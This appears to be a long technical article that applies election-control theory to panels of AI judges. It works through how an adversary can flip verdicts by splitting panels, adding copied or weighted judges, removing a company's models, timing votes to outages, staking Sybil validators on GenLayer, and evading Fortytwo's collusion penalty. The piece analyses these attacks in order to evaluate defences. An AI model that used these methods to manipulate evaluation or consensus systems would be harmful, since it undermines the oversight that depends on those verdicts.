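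In March 2026, Hemaspaandra and colleagues corrected one part of their proof for approval voting (Theorem 4.21), which concerns blocking an option when ties promote. The original method wrongly rejected some pairs of rivals, a and b, that could block the option. It rejected a pair whenever, counting only a, b and the option to be blocked, no judge approved just a or no judge approved just b. Suppose two judges approve a and c, three approve b and c, one approves only a, and one approves a and b. Option c leads with five approvals to four each for a and b. The original method found control impossible because nobody approves only b. But if the two judges who approve a and c sit with the judge who approves only a, then a beats c by 3 to 2 in that subpanel and b beats c by 4 to 3 in the other, so c never reaches the final. The corrected method handles such cases. The theorem still holds, and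 the proof for the ties-eliminate rule did not change. But an organiser who used the earlier algorithm to check a panel could have concluded wrongly that it was safe.

Under approval voting, an adversary who adds judges can avoid the hard search by adding a few more than the minimum. Splitting the panel doesn't allow this. Bui and colleagues point out that a split either works or does not, so a fast approximation algorithm would solve the original problem. The hard cases in the table therefore have no such algorithm unless P equals NP.

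### Subpanels of equal size

An organiser would probably notice if one judge sat alone and the rest sat together. Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2014), in *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition*, therefore studied splits in which the two parts differ in size by at most one voter. They considered only attempts to make an option win. For that goal, plurality with ties eliminated stays easy to control, and every hard case in the table stays hard.

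The best split sometimes divides w's supporters between the subpanels. Suppose 14 judges give six votes to a, five to w and three to b. If all five of w's supporters sit in one subpanel of seven, at least four of a's supporters sit in the other, and a reaches the final. The adversary can instead put four of w's supporters with three of a's, so that w wins that subpanel by 4 to 3. The other subpanel then has three votes for a, three for b and one for w, and the tie eliminates both a and b.

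Erdélyi and colleagues also proved that, under plurality with ties eliminated, the problem stays easy for any fixed number of subpanels. It becomes NP-complete if certain voters must stay together, for example when an organiser has to keep all the judges from one developer in the same subpanel.

### Pass and fail

When the only options are pass and fail, dividing the panel this way cannot help the losing side. Suppose fail has at least as many votes as pass. Pass can then win alone only if fail doesn't reach the final, because the full panel would not choose pass over fail. To keep fail out, pass must win one subpanel outright and at least tie in the other, unless the other is empty. But adding the two subpanels' votes would then give pass an overall majority, which contradicts the assumption. Adding copies of a judge who votes pass works only if they give pass an overall majority, whichever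 subpanel they join.

The argument depends on the full panel taking the final vote. If the outcome is instead decided by counting the subpanels' verdicts, a minority can win.

### A majority of subpanel majorities

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine AI workers that report to three leads. Each lead passes on the majority verdict from the three votes it receives, and the majority verdict among the leads is final. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a related design in which nested groups vote and send representatives.

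When nine judges are split into three subpanels of three, four judges can outvote five. Suppose four judges vote pass, and two of them sit in each of two subpanels. Those two subpanels vote pass by 2 to 1, the third votes fail by 3 to 0, and the item passes by two subpanels to one.

In general, let there be m subpanels of s judges each, with m and s both odd. Pass needs (m + 1)/2 subpanels and at least (s + 1)/2 votes in each, so the smallest number of judges that can decide the verdict is

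(m + 1)(s + 1) / 4

Any larger number of pass votes is also enough, because an extra pass vote never changes the verdict from pass to fail. The minimum is 4 of 9 judges for three subpanels of three, 9 of 25 for five subpanels of five, and 25 of 81 for nine subpanels of nine. As the number of subpanels and their size grow, the minimum share approaches a quarter. If the adversary can also choose the subpanel sizes, two judges are enough to decide the verdict of a panel with three subpanels, because each can sit alone in one subpanel while everyone else sits in the third.

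Gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, uses the same arithmetic. The party wins its own districts narrowly and concentrates its opponents in the others. *Political districting without geography* (2021) calculates that a party with 41% of the votes can win eight of ten seats this way. *Gerrymandering Planar Graphs* (2023) notes that the counties in a district usually have to be contiguous. Judges have no location, so an adversary can assign any judge to any subpanel.

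There are 280 ways to divide nine judges into three subpanels of three. If the judges are split 5–4, 60 of these divisions reverse the verdict, so a random division reverses it 21% of the time. Kohli's panel split 5–4 on 116 items. An adversary who chose the division separately for each item could have reversed all 116 verdicts, while random divisions would reverse about 25 on average.

Dividing a panel into subpanels also makes it somewhat less accurate when nobody interferes. If each vote is wrong independently with probability x, a majority of three is wrong with probability H₃(x) = 3x² − 2x³, and a panel of three subpanels of three is wrong with probability H₃(H₃(x)). With x = 20%, that is 3.0%, compared with 2.0% for a single majority vote of all nine.

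### Placing copied judges

Copies are more effective when the adversary also chooses which subpanels they join. Suppose nine judges have voted 6 to 3 for fail, with subpanel votes of 3–0, 2–1 and 1–2. If the whole panel voted as one group, the adversary would need to add four pass judges to overturn the verdict. With subpanels, two are enough, because the third subpanel already votes pass and two copies turn the second from 2–1 for fail into 3–2 for pass.

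The table shows how many copies of a pass judge the adversary needs when every original judge votes fail.

| Original panel | One vote of all judges | Copies join existing subpanels | Each copy forms its own subpanel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 subpanels of 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 subpanels of 5 | 26 | 18 | 6 |
| 9 subpanels of 9 | 82 | 50 | 10 |

In the third column, the adversary outvotes the s judges in each of (m + 1)/2 subpanels, which takes (m + 1)(s + 1)/2 copies. In the last column, the adversary adds m + 1 single-judge subpanels, which outvote the m original subpanels regardless of how many judges the original ones contain.

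Requiring subpanels of equal size rules out the attack that needs the fewest copies but leaves others. If every subpanel must have three members and the adversary can reseat everyone, adding six copies can overturn the verdict of nine unanimous judges. The 15 judges form five subpanels, and the copies win three of them by holding two seats in each. When there are many large subpanels, the copies need to make up only slightly more than a quarter of the enlarged panel, or about one for every three original judges. In a single vote, they would have to outnumber the original judges.

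An organiser can keep the subpanels and remove this advantage by having each lead report the number of pass votes instead of the majority verdict. *Selective Verification* includes this variant, in which each lead sends two bits instead of one. The counts add up to the same result as a single vote of all the judges, so how the judges are assigned to subpanels no longer affects the verdict.

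## Judges that carry unequal weight or leave together

Suppose nine judges have voted 5 to 4 for fail, and one company supplies two of the five judges who voted fail. If that company's models become unavailable, the verdict changes to pass, 4 to 3. An adversary removing judges one at a time would have to remove two, because removing the first only produces a tie.

Kohli's panel could change in this way, since OpenAI and Meta each supplied two of its nine judges. Removing either company would reverse a 5–4 verdict if both of its judges were in the majority. If the five majority votes fell at random among the judges, this would be true of at least one of the two companies on about 52% of items with a 5–4 split, or about 60 of Kohli's 116. The share may be higher in practice, because models from one family often vote alike.

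### Outages

A company's models often fail together. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic reported elevated errors on Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Mythos 5.2 and other models. According to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), this lasted 1 hour and 18 minutes. Three of the five judges in Han and Kim's comparison came from Anthropic, so a complete outage at Anthropic would have left that panel with two judges. "Elevated errors" means only that more requests fail than usual, so a panel that retries may still collect every vote.

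Several companies' services can also fail at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) describes overlapping failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, on 3 September. SpaceXAI apologised to "compute partners" for an outage at its Memphis computing centre, but no public information confirmed a common cause. Walker (2026) points out in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but simultaneous ones at all three companies are unusual.

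An adversary who controls when the panel votes can benefit from an outage without causing it, by waiting until the right company is down. An organiser can prevent this by withholding the verdict until every judge has voted, but that doesn't help if the adversary can ban a company.

### Removing whole companies

*Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* introduced a model in which adding one voter also adds others. *On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (Kellerhals, Korenwein and colleagues, 2017) extended it to deleting voters and to preventing an option from winning. In a panel of judges, a function κ gives each judge v a bundle κ(v), a set of judges that includes v. When the adversary selects v, everyone in κ(v) joins or leaves. The cap applies to the number of judges the adversary selects, not the number who join or leave. In both papers,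 a tie for first place counts as a win.

If each bundle consists of one company's judges, the bundles are disjoint (no judge belongs to two of them). When the only verdicts are pass and fail, the adversary can then find the best change by arithmetic. To get a pass, they subtract each company's pass votes from its fail votes and remove the companies with the largest differences.

An organiser can make a verdict harder to reverse by capping the number of judges each company supplies. If no company supplies more than q judges, removing one company changes the margin by at most q votes, so reversing a margin of m requires removing at least (m + 1)/q companies. With at most two judges per company, a 6–3 verdict survives the loss of any one company.

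With many options, making one of them win becomes NP-hard even when the bundles are disjoint, because a company's judges may support both the adversary's option c and some of its rivals. In the proof by Kellerhals and colleagues for adding judges, each available company has one judge who votes for c and others who vote for various rivals. The adversary can add at most h companies, and every rival starts h − 1 votes ahead of c. Option c can catch up only if the adversary adds h companies and no rival gains more than one vote. The adversary therefore needs h companies, no two of which support the same rival. This is the independent set problem, which asks for h points in a network with no two linked. It is W[1]-hard when h is the parameter, so a small cap on h probably doesn't make large instances manageable.

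Blocking c stays easy when the bundles are disjoint. For each rival, the adversary ranks the companies by how much adding or removing each one would help that rival against c, then picks from the top of the list.

The computational hardness of making an option win gives current panels almost no protection. Kohli's nine judges came from seven companies, so an adversary, or an organiser checking the verdict, needs to try at most 127 combinations of companies to remove.

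### Overlapping bundles

Bundles can overlap, for example when a judge depends on both a developer and a data centre and fails when either does. The problem can then be hard even with two options, as a small variation on a proof by Kellerhals and colleagues shows. Suppose one judge votes pass and has a bundle of its own. All the others vote fail, and removing any of them also removes the judges linked to it. Pass beats fail only if every judge who voted fail leaves, so the adversary has to solve the dominating set problem, as in some of the proofs for rubric panels.

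The results in the table are for plurality and hold for both adding and deleting judges. "Symmetric" means that if selecting u also moves v, then selecting v also moves u. "Hard" means NP-hard.

| Bundles | Number of options | Making an option win | Blocking an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, at most two judges | any | easy | easy |
| Symmetric, at most three judges | two | easy | easy |
| Symmetric, at most three judges | any | hard | easy |
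| Disjoint, any size | any | hard | easy |
| Symmetric, any size | two | hard | hard |
| No restriction on overlap, at most three judges | two | hard | hard |

*Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* proves that changing the verdict by adding judges is NP-hard even with bundles of two, if the bundles need not be symmetric and there are many options.

With symmetric bundles of at most three, each judge is linked to at most two others, so the judges form chains and rings. When there are two options, the adversary can work out the best selections for each chain or ring separately and then combine them. The same method makes it easy to block an option, because the adversary can compare that option with one rival at a time.

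When there are many options, rings of judges can encode a logical puzzle. In the proof for deleting judges, each ring represents a statement that is either true or false. Each ring has eight judges, and supporters of the leading option alternate with supporters of other rivals. The cap allows two selections per ring, and the adversary must use them to remove all four of the leader's supporters. This can be done in only two ways, one representing "true" and the other "false". Each of the other rivals represents a condition and must lose at least one vote, which happens only if the chosen true or false values satisfy that condition.

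Adding overlapping bundles of judges is still hard without the cap. An adversary who can add single judges without limit adds everyone who votes for c. But a bundle may also bring votes for rivals, and Kellerhals and colleagues proved that deciding whether any selection of bundles works is NP-hard, even with three options. So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a plan within any fixed multiple of the smallest one, because such a method would have to find a successful plan whenever one exists.

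### Judges with several votes

A single action can also move several votes when one judge has more weight than the others. Organisers often have good reasons for unequal weights. *AGORA* (2026) estimates how reliable each judge is and uses the estimates to combine their scores. In tests on 100 random pools of judges, its results matched the order of human ratings better than those of the standard methods tested. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) used up to 18 judges to rank 45 models, and found that weighting by reliability did at least as well as equal weights in every configuration.

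Weights can't correct mistakes that the judges share. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and another established method, with access to the correct answers. The methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2013), in *Weighted Electoral Control*, examined how weights affect an adversary's task. A judge of weight 5 counts as five votes, but adding or deleting that judge counts only once toward the cap. Under plurality, the adversary starts with the heaviest judges. The same idea works when the number of answers is fixed and each judge approves a fixed number of them. The adversary groups the judges by which answers they approve, then tries every way of dividing the cap among the groups, taking the heaviest judges from each.

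Adding the heaviest judge first can fail under the Borda count. Suppose one judge of weight 1 ranks the answers b, w, a, giving b two points and w one. The pool has two judges, of weights 1 and 2, who both rank the answers a, w, b. Adding the lighter judge ties all three answers at two points, which this paper counts as a win for w. Adding the heavier judge instead puts a ahead of w, four points to three.

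Faliszewski and colleagues proved that when the number of options is fixed at three or more, adding judges and deleting judges are both NP-complete under every scoring rule that awards at least three different point values. Both are easy under all other scoring rules, and blocking an option is easy under every scoring rule.

### Three answers are enough

Changing the verdict by adding or deleting weighted judges is NP-hard, even with only three answers, under every rule that picks the Condorcet winner (an answer that beats every other head-to-head) whenever one exists. If the rule's winner is quick to compute, as it is under the Schulze method, the problem is NP-complete. When judges have equal weight, the problem can be solved in polynomial time under the Schulze method for any fixed number of answers.

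The proof uses the partition problem, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly half the total. For the list 3, 4, 5 and 6, which totals 18, the panel has one judge of weight 1 who ranks the answers w, a, b, and one of weight 18 who ranks them b, w, a. The pool has four judges, with weights 6, 8, 10 and 12 (twice the numbers on the list), who all rank the answers a, w, b.

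Each added judge helps w against b but hurts it against a. The added judges' total weight must be at least 18 for w to beat b and at most 18 for w to beat a, so it must be exactly 18. Adding the judges of weights 6 and 12 makes w beat both rivals by 19 to 18, as does adding those of weights 8 and 10. If the judges of weights 8 and 12 are added, w loses to a by 20 to 19, and if those of weights 6 and 10 are added, it loses to b by 18 to 17. In general, w can win exactly when the original list splits into two parts with equal totals.

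This hardness depends on weights with many digits. If an organiser rounds reliability scores to two digits and the judges choose among three answers, an adversary can list every combination of margins the available judges can produce in a table small enough to compute.

But when there are many answers, even small weights make some easy problems hard. The table covers panels whose judges each approve or reject a fixed number of answers. "Hard" means NP-complete.

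| What each judge does | Adding, equal weights | Adding, unequal weights | Deleting, equal weights | Deleting, unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves exactly one | easy | easy | easy | easy |
| Approves exactly two | easy | easy | easy | hard |
| Approves exactly three | easy | hard | hard | hard |
| Rejects exactly one | easy | easy | easy | easy |
| Rejects exactly two | easy | hard | easy | easy |
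| Rejects exactly three | hard | hard | easy | hard |

Any two different weights make the problem hard for deleting judges who approve two answers and for adding judges who reject two. Weights of 1 and 3 are enough in the other two cases that change from easy to hard.

### Getting close to the smallest change

An adversary who can add more judges than the minimum has fast methods for these approval rules. Faliszewski and colleagues analysed a greedy method that goes through the judges who approve w, from heaviest to lightest, and adds each one who rejects some answer that is still ahead of w. When each judge approves t answers, with t at least 3, the method adds at most t times the minimum number of judges.

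It can take that many. Suppose a judge of weight 6 has approved a, b and d. The pool has a judge of weight 6 who approves w and two other answers that have no votes yet. It also has three judges of weight 9, who each approve w and a different pair from a, b and d. The greedy method adds all three of the heavier judges, although adding only the lighter one would bring w level with a, b and d.

A second method treats the task as a covering problem, in which each judge "covers" the rivals it rejects. As with equal weights, its solution is worse than the best one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of answers.

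Made-to-order judges who all rank w first make the adversary's problem easy again under head-to-head comparison, whatever the judges' weights. They don't help in this way when each judge must approve exactly two of three or more answers, because the adversary then has to decide which rival gets each judge's second approval. With unequal weights, dividing those approvals so that no rival overtakes w is NP-complete. Choosing from a pool of ready-made judges is easy under the same rule if the number of answers is fixed.

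### A weight of 100 and 100 copies

A judge of weight 100 contributes as many votes as 100 copies of a judge of weight 1. But an adversary can choose to add just 37 of the copies, whereas it must add all of the weighted judge's votes or none, because "weights are indivisible", as Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra put it.

In the partition example, suppose the pool holds 36 copies of a judge of weight 1 instead of four judges with a total weight of 36. The adversary can make w win by adding exactly 18 copies, without having to find judges whose weights add up to 18. This takes 18 additions, compared with two for the weighted judges. An adversary who can add only a few judges therefore does better with weighted ones, but copies make it easier to reach an exact number of votes.

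The same difference explains why control problems are hard more often with weights than with counts. When the number of answers is fixed, the integer programs need only one variable per judge type if judges are counted equally, but may need a separate yes-or-no variable for every judge if they are weighted. The number of variables then grows with the pool, so Lenstra's method no longer guarantees a polynomial running time.

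### Running several copies of every judge

An organiser can copy judges too. If they run r copies of each judge and the copies vote identically, a margin of m votes becomes rm. An adversary who deletes single copies then needs rm deletions instead of m to force a tie, and rm + 1 instead of m + 1 to reverse the verdict. The table shows how many changes are needed to reverse a 5–4 verdict when r is 10.

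| What the adversary changes | One copy of each judge (5–4) | Ten copies of each judge (50–40) |
|---|---|---|
| Adds single judges | 2 | 11 |
| Deletes single copies | 2 | 11 |
| Replaces single copies | 1 | 6 |
| Removes whole models | 2 | 2 |
| Removes a company with two models in the majority | 1 | 1 |

Replication therefore protects against an adversary who can make individual requests fail, but not against one who can ban a model or a company. It also makes the panel ten times as expensive to run. If the organiser is only worried about added judges, giving each original judge a weight of 10 and each added judge a weight of 1 has the same effect without the extra runs. Both defences fail if added judges are also replicated or given a weight of 10, because two added models would then have 20 votes.

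Under head-to-head comparison, replication can even create an opportunity for the adversary. Suppose four judges compare w with rivals a, b, d and e:

- Judge 1 ranks w above a, b and d.
- Judge 2 ranks w above a and e.
- Judge 3 ranks w above b and e.
- Judge 4 ranks w above d and e.

Each judge ranks the remaining rivals above w. In the full panel, w ties with a, b and d at 2 to 2, and deleting judges cannot make w beat all four rivals. If the organiser runs two copies of each judge, the adversary can delete one copy each of Judges 2, 3 and 4. This leaves five votes, two from Judge 1 and one from each of the others, and w beats every rival by 3 to 2.

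## GenLayer, an open network of AI validators

GenLayer is a blockchain on which AI models vote on questions that ordinary programs cannot settle, such as whether a freelancer's work met its specification. Its judges are called validators, and anyone who locks up enough of the network's token, GEN, can add one. No organiser picks the judges, so the network relies on its rules for joining, drawing a panel and appealing to defend against an adversary who adds judges.

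The network still appears to be in testing. GenLayer's roadmap has three test networks, Asimov, Bradbury and Clarke, followed by security audits and then the main network. Bradbury launched in March 2026, according to Stakely's *GenLayer launches Bradbury, its new testnet for testing AI within blockchain consensus* (2026). In July, the GenLayer Foundation and other companies launched Internet Court, an open standard for settling disputes between AI agents, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026).

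### From five validators to a thousand

GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* describes how the network decides a case. The network draws five validators at random, and one of them, the leader, proposes a result. The others work out their own results with their own language models, then vote on whether the leader's result is equivalent to theirs. The application's developer defines what counts as equivalent. For a hurricane insurance claim, two results might be equivalent if both confirm the hurricane and roughly agree on its category and location. If at least three of the five validators agree, the network provisionally accepts the leader's result. Otherwise, a new leader proposes a result.

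Anyone can appeal within a limited period by posting a bond. Under the procedure in GenLayer Labs' *Basic Concepts of GenLayer Fee Distribution*, seven validators new to the case vote on whether to overturn the result. If they overturn it, a new leader makes a proposal, and 11 validators from the two earlier groups vote on it. If the appeal succeeds, the appellant gets back 1.5 times the bond; otherwise, they lose it all.

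Further appeals bring in more validators. GenLayer Labs' *GenLayer Fee Distribution Simulator* lists appeal groups of 7, 13, 25, 49, 97, 193, 385, 769 and 1,000 validators. Its full rounds have 5, 11, 23, 47, 95, 191, 383, 767 and 1,000. The bond depends on the size of the round, but the simulator's description gives no amount. Unchained's *How GenLayer Is Building a Court System for Disputes Between AI Agents* mentions up to 1,500 validators, although GenLayer's staking rules currently allow only 1,000 active ones.

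### Control without choosing the judges

In election-control terms, a new validator adds a judge to the pool, and an appeal adds judges to the panel for one case. Knocking a validator offline would delete a judge, but the network replaces an unresponsive validator if a reserve is available. Each panel is drawn at random, so an adversary can only change the odds of a given verdict.

The adversary's own validators don't have to run a language model. They can vote as instructed, which makes them made-to-order judges. If the network is large, the binomial distribution gives the adversary's chance of holding a majority in a random group. An adversary with one third of the network has a (40 + 10 + 1)/243 = 51/243, or about 21%, chance of holding a majority in a group of five. The table gives the chance for the group sizes used in the first three appeals, treating each group as a new random draw.

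| Group | Adversary has one third | 40% | 60% | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vote, 5 validators | 21.0% | 31.7% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| First appeal, 7 | 17.3% | 29.0% | 71.0% | 82.7% |
| Second full round, 11 | 12.2% | 24.7% | 75.3% | 87.8% |
| Second appeal, 13 | 10.4% | 22.9% | 77.1% | 89.6% |
| Third full round, 23 | 4.8% | 16.4% | 83.6% | 95.2% |
| Third appeal, 25 | 4.2% | 15.4% | 84.6% | 95.8% |
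| Fourth full round, 47 | 0.9% | 8.2% | 91.8% | 99.1% |

Larger groups lower an adversary's chances if it controls less than half of the network and raise them if it controls more. When every active validator votes, whichever side has the majority is certain to win. GenLayer lets users pay for such a vote immediately, which removes the randomness of selecting validators but would help an adversary who already has a majority.

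An adversary with a majority of the first five seats can block a result, but to get a false one accepted it also needs a leader who proposes it. If the adversary controls one third of the network, it holds both the leader's seat and a majority 33 times in 243, or about 14% of the time. Another 18 times in 243, it holds a majority but the leader is honest. It can then reject proposals until one of its own validators becomes leader, provided the same five validators stay on the case.

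An appeal by the other side makes a false result much harder to keep. The adversary needs three of the first five seats and then four of the seven new ones, which happens about 3.6% of the time. This protection works only if somebody notices the false result and posts the bond.

Taking validators offline could help an adversary who is one seat short of a majority. Suppose they control one third of the network and two of the five seats, and they disable the other three validators. They then have a 19/27 chance, or about 70%, of getting at least one of the three replacement seats. The adversary would have to find and attack the right machines between the draw and the vote, and GenLayer argues that random selection makes its validators hard to target. The attack would also cost its victims money, because GenLayer cuts the stake of validators that miss their deadline.

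These figures assume that the network is much larger than the group. Sample output in GenLayer's validator guide shows 33 validators on Asimov. If an adversary owned 11 of them and each validator were equally likely to be selected, the adversary would hold a majority of five seats 19.3% of the time and of 11 seats 7.7% of the time. It could never hold a majority of 23 seats, because that would take 12 validators.

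### What an identity costs

GenLayer requires a stake of at least 42,000 GEN per validator, which limits how many validators an adversary can afford to add. Suppose the network has 100 honest validators, each with the minimum stake. An adversary who wants to own one third of the enlarged network has to add 50 validators and lock up 2.1 million GEN. Owning half takes 100 validators and 4.2 million GEN.

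The adversary can withdraw the stake, minus any penalties, after a wait of seven epochs of about a day each, so the main cost is tying up the tokens. On a test network, a "faucet" may hand out tokens for free, which can remove even that cost.

New stakes take two epochs to become active. Since the company expects most cases to take less than an hour, an adversary usually can't join in response to a particular case. They have to set up their validators beforehand and wait for a case where the draw picks enough of them.

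The chance of being drawn depends on a validator's weight:

Weight = (0.6 × own stake + 0.4 × delegated stake)^0.5

Delegated stake is GEN that other holders assign to the validator. GenLayer uses the square root to limit the influence of large holders, but this also gives them an incentive to split their stake, because dividing it equally among k validators multiplies its total weight by √k.

Suppose an adversary has 1,050,000 GEN, enough for 25 minimum stakes, and 75 other validators each have the minimum stake. With a single validator, the adversary has 5 of 80 units of weight and can presumably fill only one of the five seats in a group, so it can never hold a majority. With 25 validators, it has 25 of 100 units and holds at least three of the five seats 9.8% of the time. GenLayer allows this split. Its *Staking Contract Guide* states that "A single address can create multiple validators",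 as long as each has its own stake and operator address.

Penalties may not deter this adversary. Validators who vote with the minority in a full round lose part of their fees, so when the adversary holds three of five seats, the two honest validators are penalized. The adversary's validators are penalized only if an appeal overturns their result.

### Appealing after seeing the votes

An adversary who loses the first vote can see the result before deciding whether to pay for an appeal. This resembles online control, in which votes arrive in sequence. In that setting, control by adding or deleting voters is still easy to compute under plurality, but Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe also found in their 2012 paper that control by sorting arriving voters into two groups is coNP-hard even under plurality. A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose "no" answers one can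 check quickly.

An adversary in GenLayer usually cannot guarantee success, because the next validators are chosen at random, but can still work out when an appeal is worthwhile. Suppose an honest leader's result has won the first vote and the adversary controls one third of the network. The adversary needs the seven new validators to overturn the result, and then needs six of the 11 seats in the next round. Those seats go to the 12 members of the two earlier groups minus one, assumed here to be the first leader.

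| Adversary's seats in the first vote | Seats needed among the seven | Chance of success | Changing the verdict must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 17.3% | 4.3 bonds |
| 1 | 5 | 4.5% | 16 bonds |
| 0 | 6 | 0.7% | 108 bonds |

The last column accounts for the bond. The adversary gains half a bond if the seven overturn the result, which happens 17.3% of the time, and otherwise loses the whole bond. The average loss is 0.74 bonds, and dividing it by the chance of success gives the break-even value. The calculation leaves out fees and later appeals.

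The adversary therefore does best to appeal only after a close vote. Keeping the original validators on the case makes an appeal harder to win, since their votes against the adversary still count in the next round.

### The jury theorem and model diversity

GenLayer cites Condorcet's jury theorem as the basis for its design. GenLayer's *Making AI on the Blockchain Safe* states the theorem's condition that the judges be independent and "sufficiently correct", and argues that an attacker is less likely to fool three models out of five than a single model.

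A larger panel is harder to fool if the attack fools each model less than half the time and the models fail independently. If a hidden instruction has a 30% chance of fooling each model, it fools a majority of five models 16% of the time and a majority of 11 only 8% of the time. But if the chance is 60%, it fools a majority of five 68% of the time, so one validator would be safer than five.

Shared weaknesses remove most of the benefit. With a correlation of 0.39, about what Kohli measured among the errors of nine models, the beta-binomial formula used earlier for copied judges turns a 30% chance for each model into 27% for a majority of five. No larger group brings it below about 25%. Appeals would then add many validators but little protection, even if every operator were honest.

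The validators' independence depends on which models their operators choose. GenLayer has described each validator as connected to a "unique" language model, which is hard to achieve literally with up to 1,000 validators and far fewer leading models. The staking rules require separate stakes and operator addresses, but not separate models. One operator can run many validators on the same model, and many unrelated operators can choose the same model because it is cheap and reliable.

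The fee rules may even encourage operators to use the same model as most others, because operators lose fees when they vote with the minority. A better but unusual model could cost its operator money whenever it correctly disagrees with the majority, unless an appeal succeeds.

GenLayer also recommends "greyboxing", in which each validator cleans and rephrases the prompt before passing it to the model. If validators do this differently, an attack written for one may fail on another. Greyboxing may do less to prevent errors that no attack caused, since rewording the prompt hardly changed the effective number of votes in Kohli's panel.

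### Fortytwo's tests and reputations

*Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which getting an identity takes computation instead of tokens. A new node must answer test questions in its chosen subjects before it can take part. Once admitted, it answers users' questions and compares other nodes' answers in pairs. A version of the Bradley–Terry model combines the comparisons, giving more weight to nodes with a good record.

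In a test with about 35 nodes running three models, this method answered 85.9% of graduate-level science questions correctly, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote among the same models. When up to 30% of the nodes were malicious, accuracy stayed above 70%, but those nodes may still have changed a substantial share of the network's answers.

The entry tests make k identities require k times the resources of one. They do not ensure that the identities use different models, because a copy of a competent model passes as easily as the original. Nodes are not allowed to compare their own answers with those of others, but an adversary with two nodes can have each favour the other's answers.

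To detect this, the network records how often node i ranks node j's answer in the top half. If nodes ranked one another at random, the expected rate with N nodes would be N/(2(N − 1)), or 51% for 35 nodes. When the rate c exceeds a threshold, typically 1.2 times the expected one, the network multiplies the weight by

exp(−λ(c − threshold))

Here λ sets the severity of the penalty and is typically between 10 and 20. With 35 nodes, the threshold is about 62%. If λ is 10, two nodes that always support each other keep 2% of the weight, while two that do so 70% of the time keep 44%. There is no penalty below the threshold, so an adversary's nodes could behave normally in most rounds and support each other only in the few that matter.

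The formula can also penalise honest agreement. If one node's answers are so good that another ranks them in the top half 90% of the time, the weight falls to 6%, even without collusion. Copies of one honest model might also be penalised if they rank answers in their own style higher.

Larin and colleagues report that in their simulations, running several identities was never profitable when λ was above 10 and the entry tests cost much more than normal operation. Their calculation counts only the rewards the network pays. An adversary with a financial stake in a verdict might accept a loss on the network to change that verdict.

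A node whose reputation falls too low has to retake the tests. Larin and colleagues also tie each reputation to a cryptographic key to prevent people from buying reputations, although an owner could presumably sell the key.

### Reported attacks

There seem to be no public reports of a successful attack on the voting of GenLayer or Fortytwo. This is only weak evidence that GenLayer is secure, because a test network has little for an attacker to steal. The company invites security researchers to attack Asimov, and it plans to use Bradbury to study how to reward and penalize honest, lazy and malicious validators.

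## Aggregation rules built to resist added judges

GenLayer tries to limit added judges by making each one expensive. An organiser can instead combine votes or scores so that extra judges have little influence. Researchers have worked on robust averages, voting rules that ignore duplicate ballots, lower weights for judges that resemble one another, and records of where each judge's evidence came from.

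### Robust averages

Many panels average their judges' scores, and a single extreme score can move an average a long way. Such scores also occur without an attack, for example when software cannot read a judge's output and records a zero for every attribute. In the experiments for *RoPoLL*, which researchers at Amazon Web Services released in June 2026, this happened to the smallest judge, Gemma-4B, on 33% of one set of multilingual items.

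RoPoLL replaces the mean with the geometric median. If each judge scores an answer on d attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, its scores form a point yᵢ in d-dimensional space. The geometric median is the point z that minimises the total distance to all the judges' points:

Σ ‖z − yᵢ‖

With one attribute, this rule is the ordinary median. With several attributes, it can discount a judge whose scores look plausible individually but not in combination.

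Statisticians measure robustness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of scores whose replacement can move the result arbitrarily far. Replacing a single score is enough for the mean. The geometric median requires replacing at least half the scores, so a panel of three withstands one replaced judge but not two.

One judge can't move the mean arbitrarily far on a fixed scale. If the software rejects scores outside a range of 0 to 4, one judge can move the mean of a panel of N judges by at most 4/N. *RoPoLL* reports its largest gap, a typical error of about 4,951 for the mean and 9.2 for the geometric median, on corrupted scores that mostly lie far outside the scale. A range check would have caught most of those scores. The geometric median's estimate is also useless in this case, because an error of 9.2 is more than twice the width of the scale.

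In another test, the researchers corrupted each judge's scores on 30% of items but kept them within the scale, setting every attribute at random to its lowest or highest value. On HelpSteer 2, a dataset with human ratings, the geometric median of three small judges then had a typical error of 1.18, compared with about 1.45 for their mean. Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 18 times as many parameters as the three combined, had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. Without corruption, using the geometric median instead of the mean raised the error by at most 6.4%, and in half the cases by 0.9% or less.

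At a corruption rate of 30%, at least two of the three judges have corrupted scores on about 22% of items. Two corrupted judges rarely agreed because the false scores were random, but an adversary would make them agree. If two of the three judges give identical scores, the geometric median equals those scores regardless of the third judge's score, while the mean moves only two thirds of the way from the third judge's score to theirs. An adversary who controls a majority therefore has more influence over the result under the robust rule than under the mean.

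No rule that uses only the scores can reliably recover the honest score when an adversary may control a majority of the judges. Suppose five of nine judges give an answer 2 points and the other four give it 4. The scores are the same whether the adversary supplied the five judges or the four, so a rule that returns the honest score in one case must return the adversary's score in the other.

Replacing a minority of the judges can change a verdict even under a robust rule. Such a rule keeps the result close to the honest scores, but those scores may lie on both sides of the pass mark. The table uses a scale of 1 to 5 and a pass mark of 3. It shows how many of nine judges an adversary must replace with judges who score 5 to raise the result to the pass mark.

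| Original scores | Using the mean | Using the median |
|---|---|---|
| Nine judges give 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Five give 1, four give 3 | 3 | 1 |

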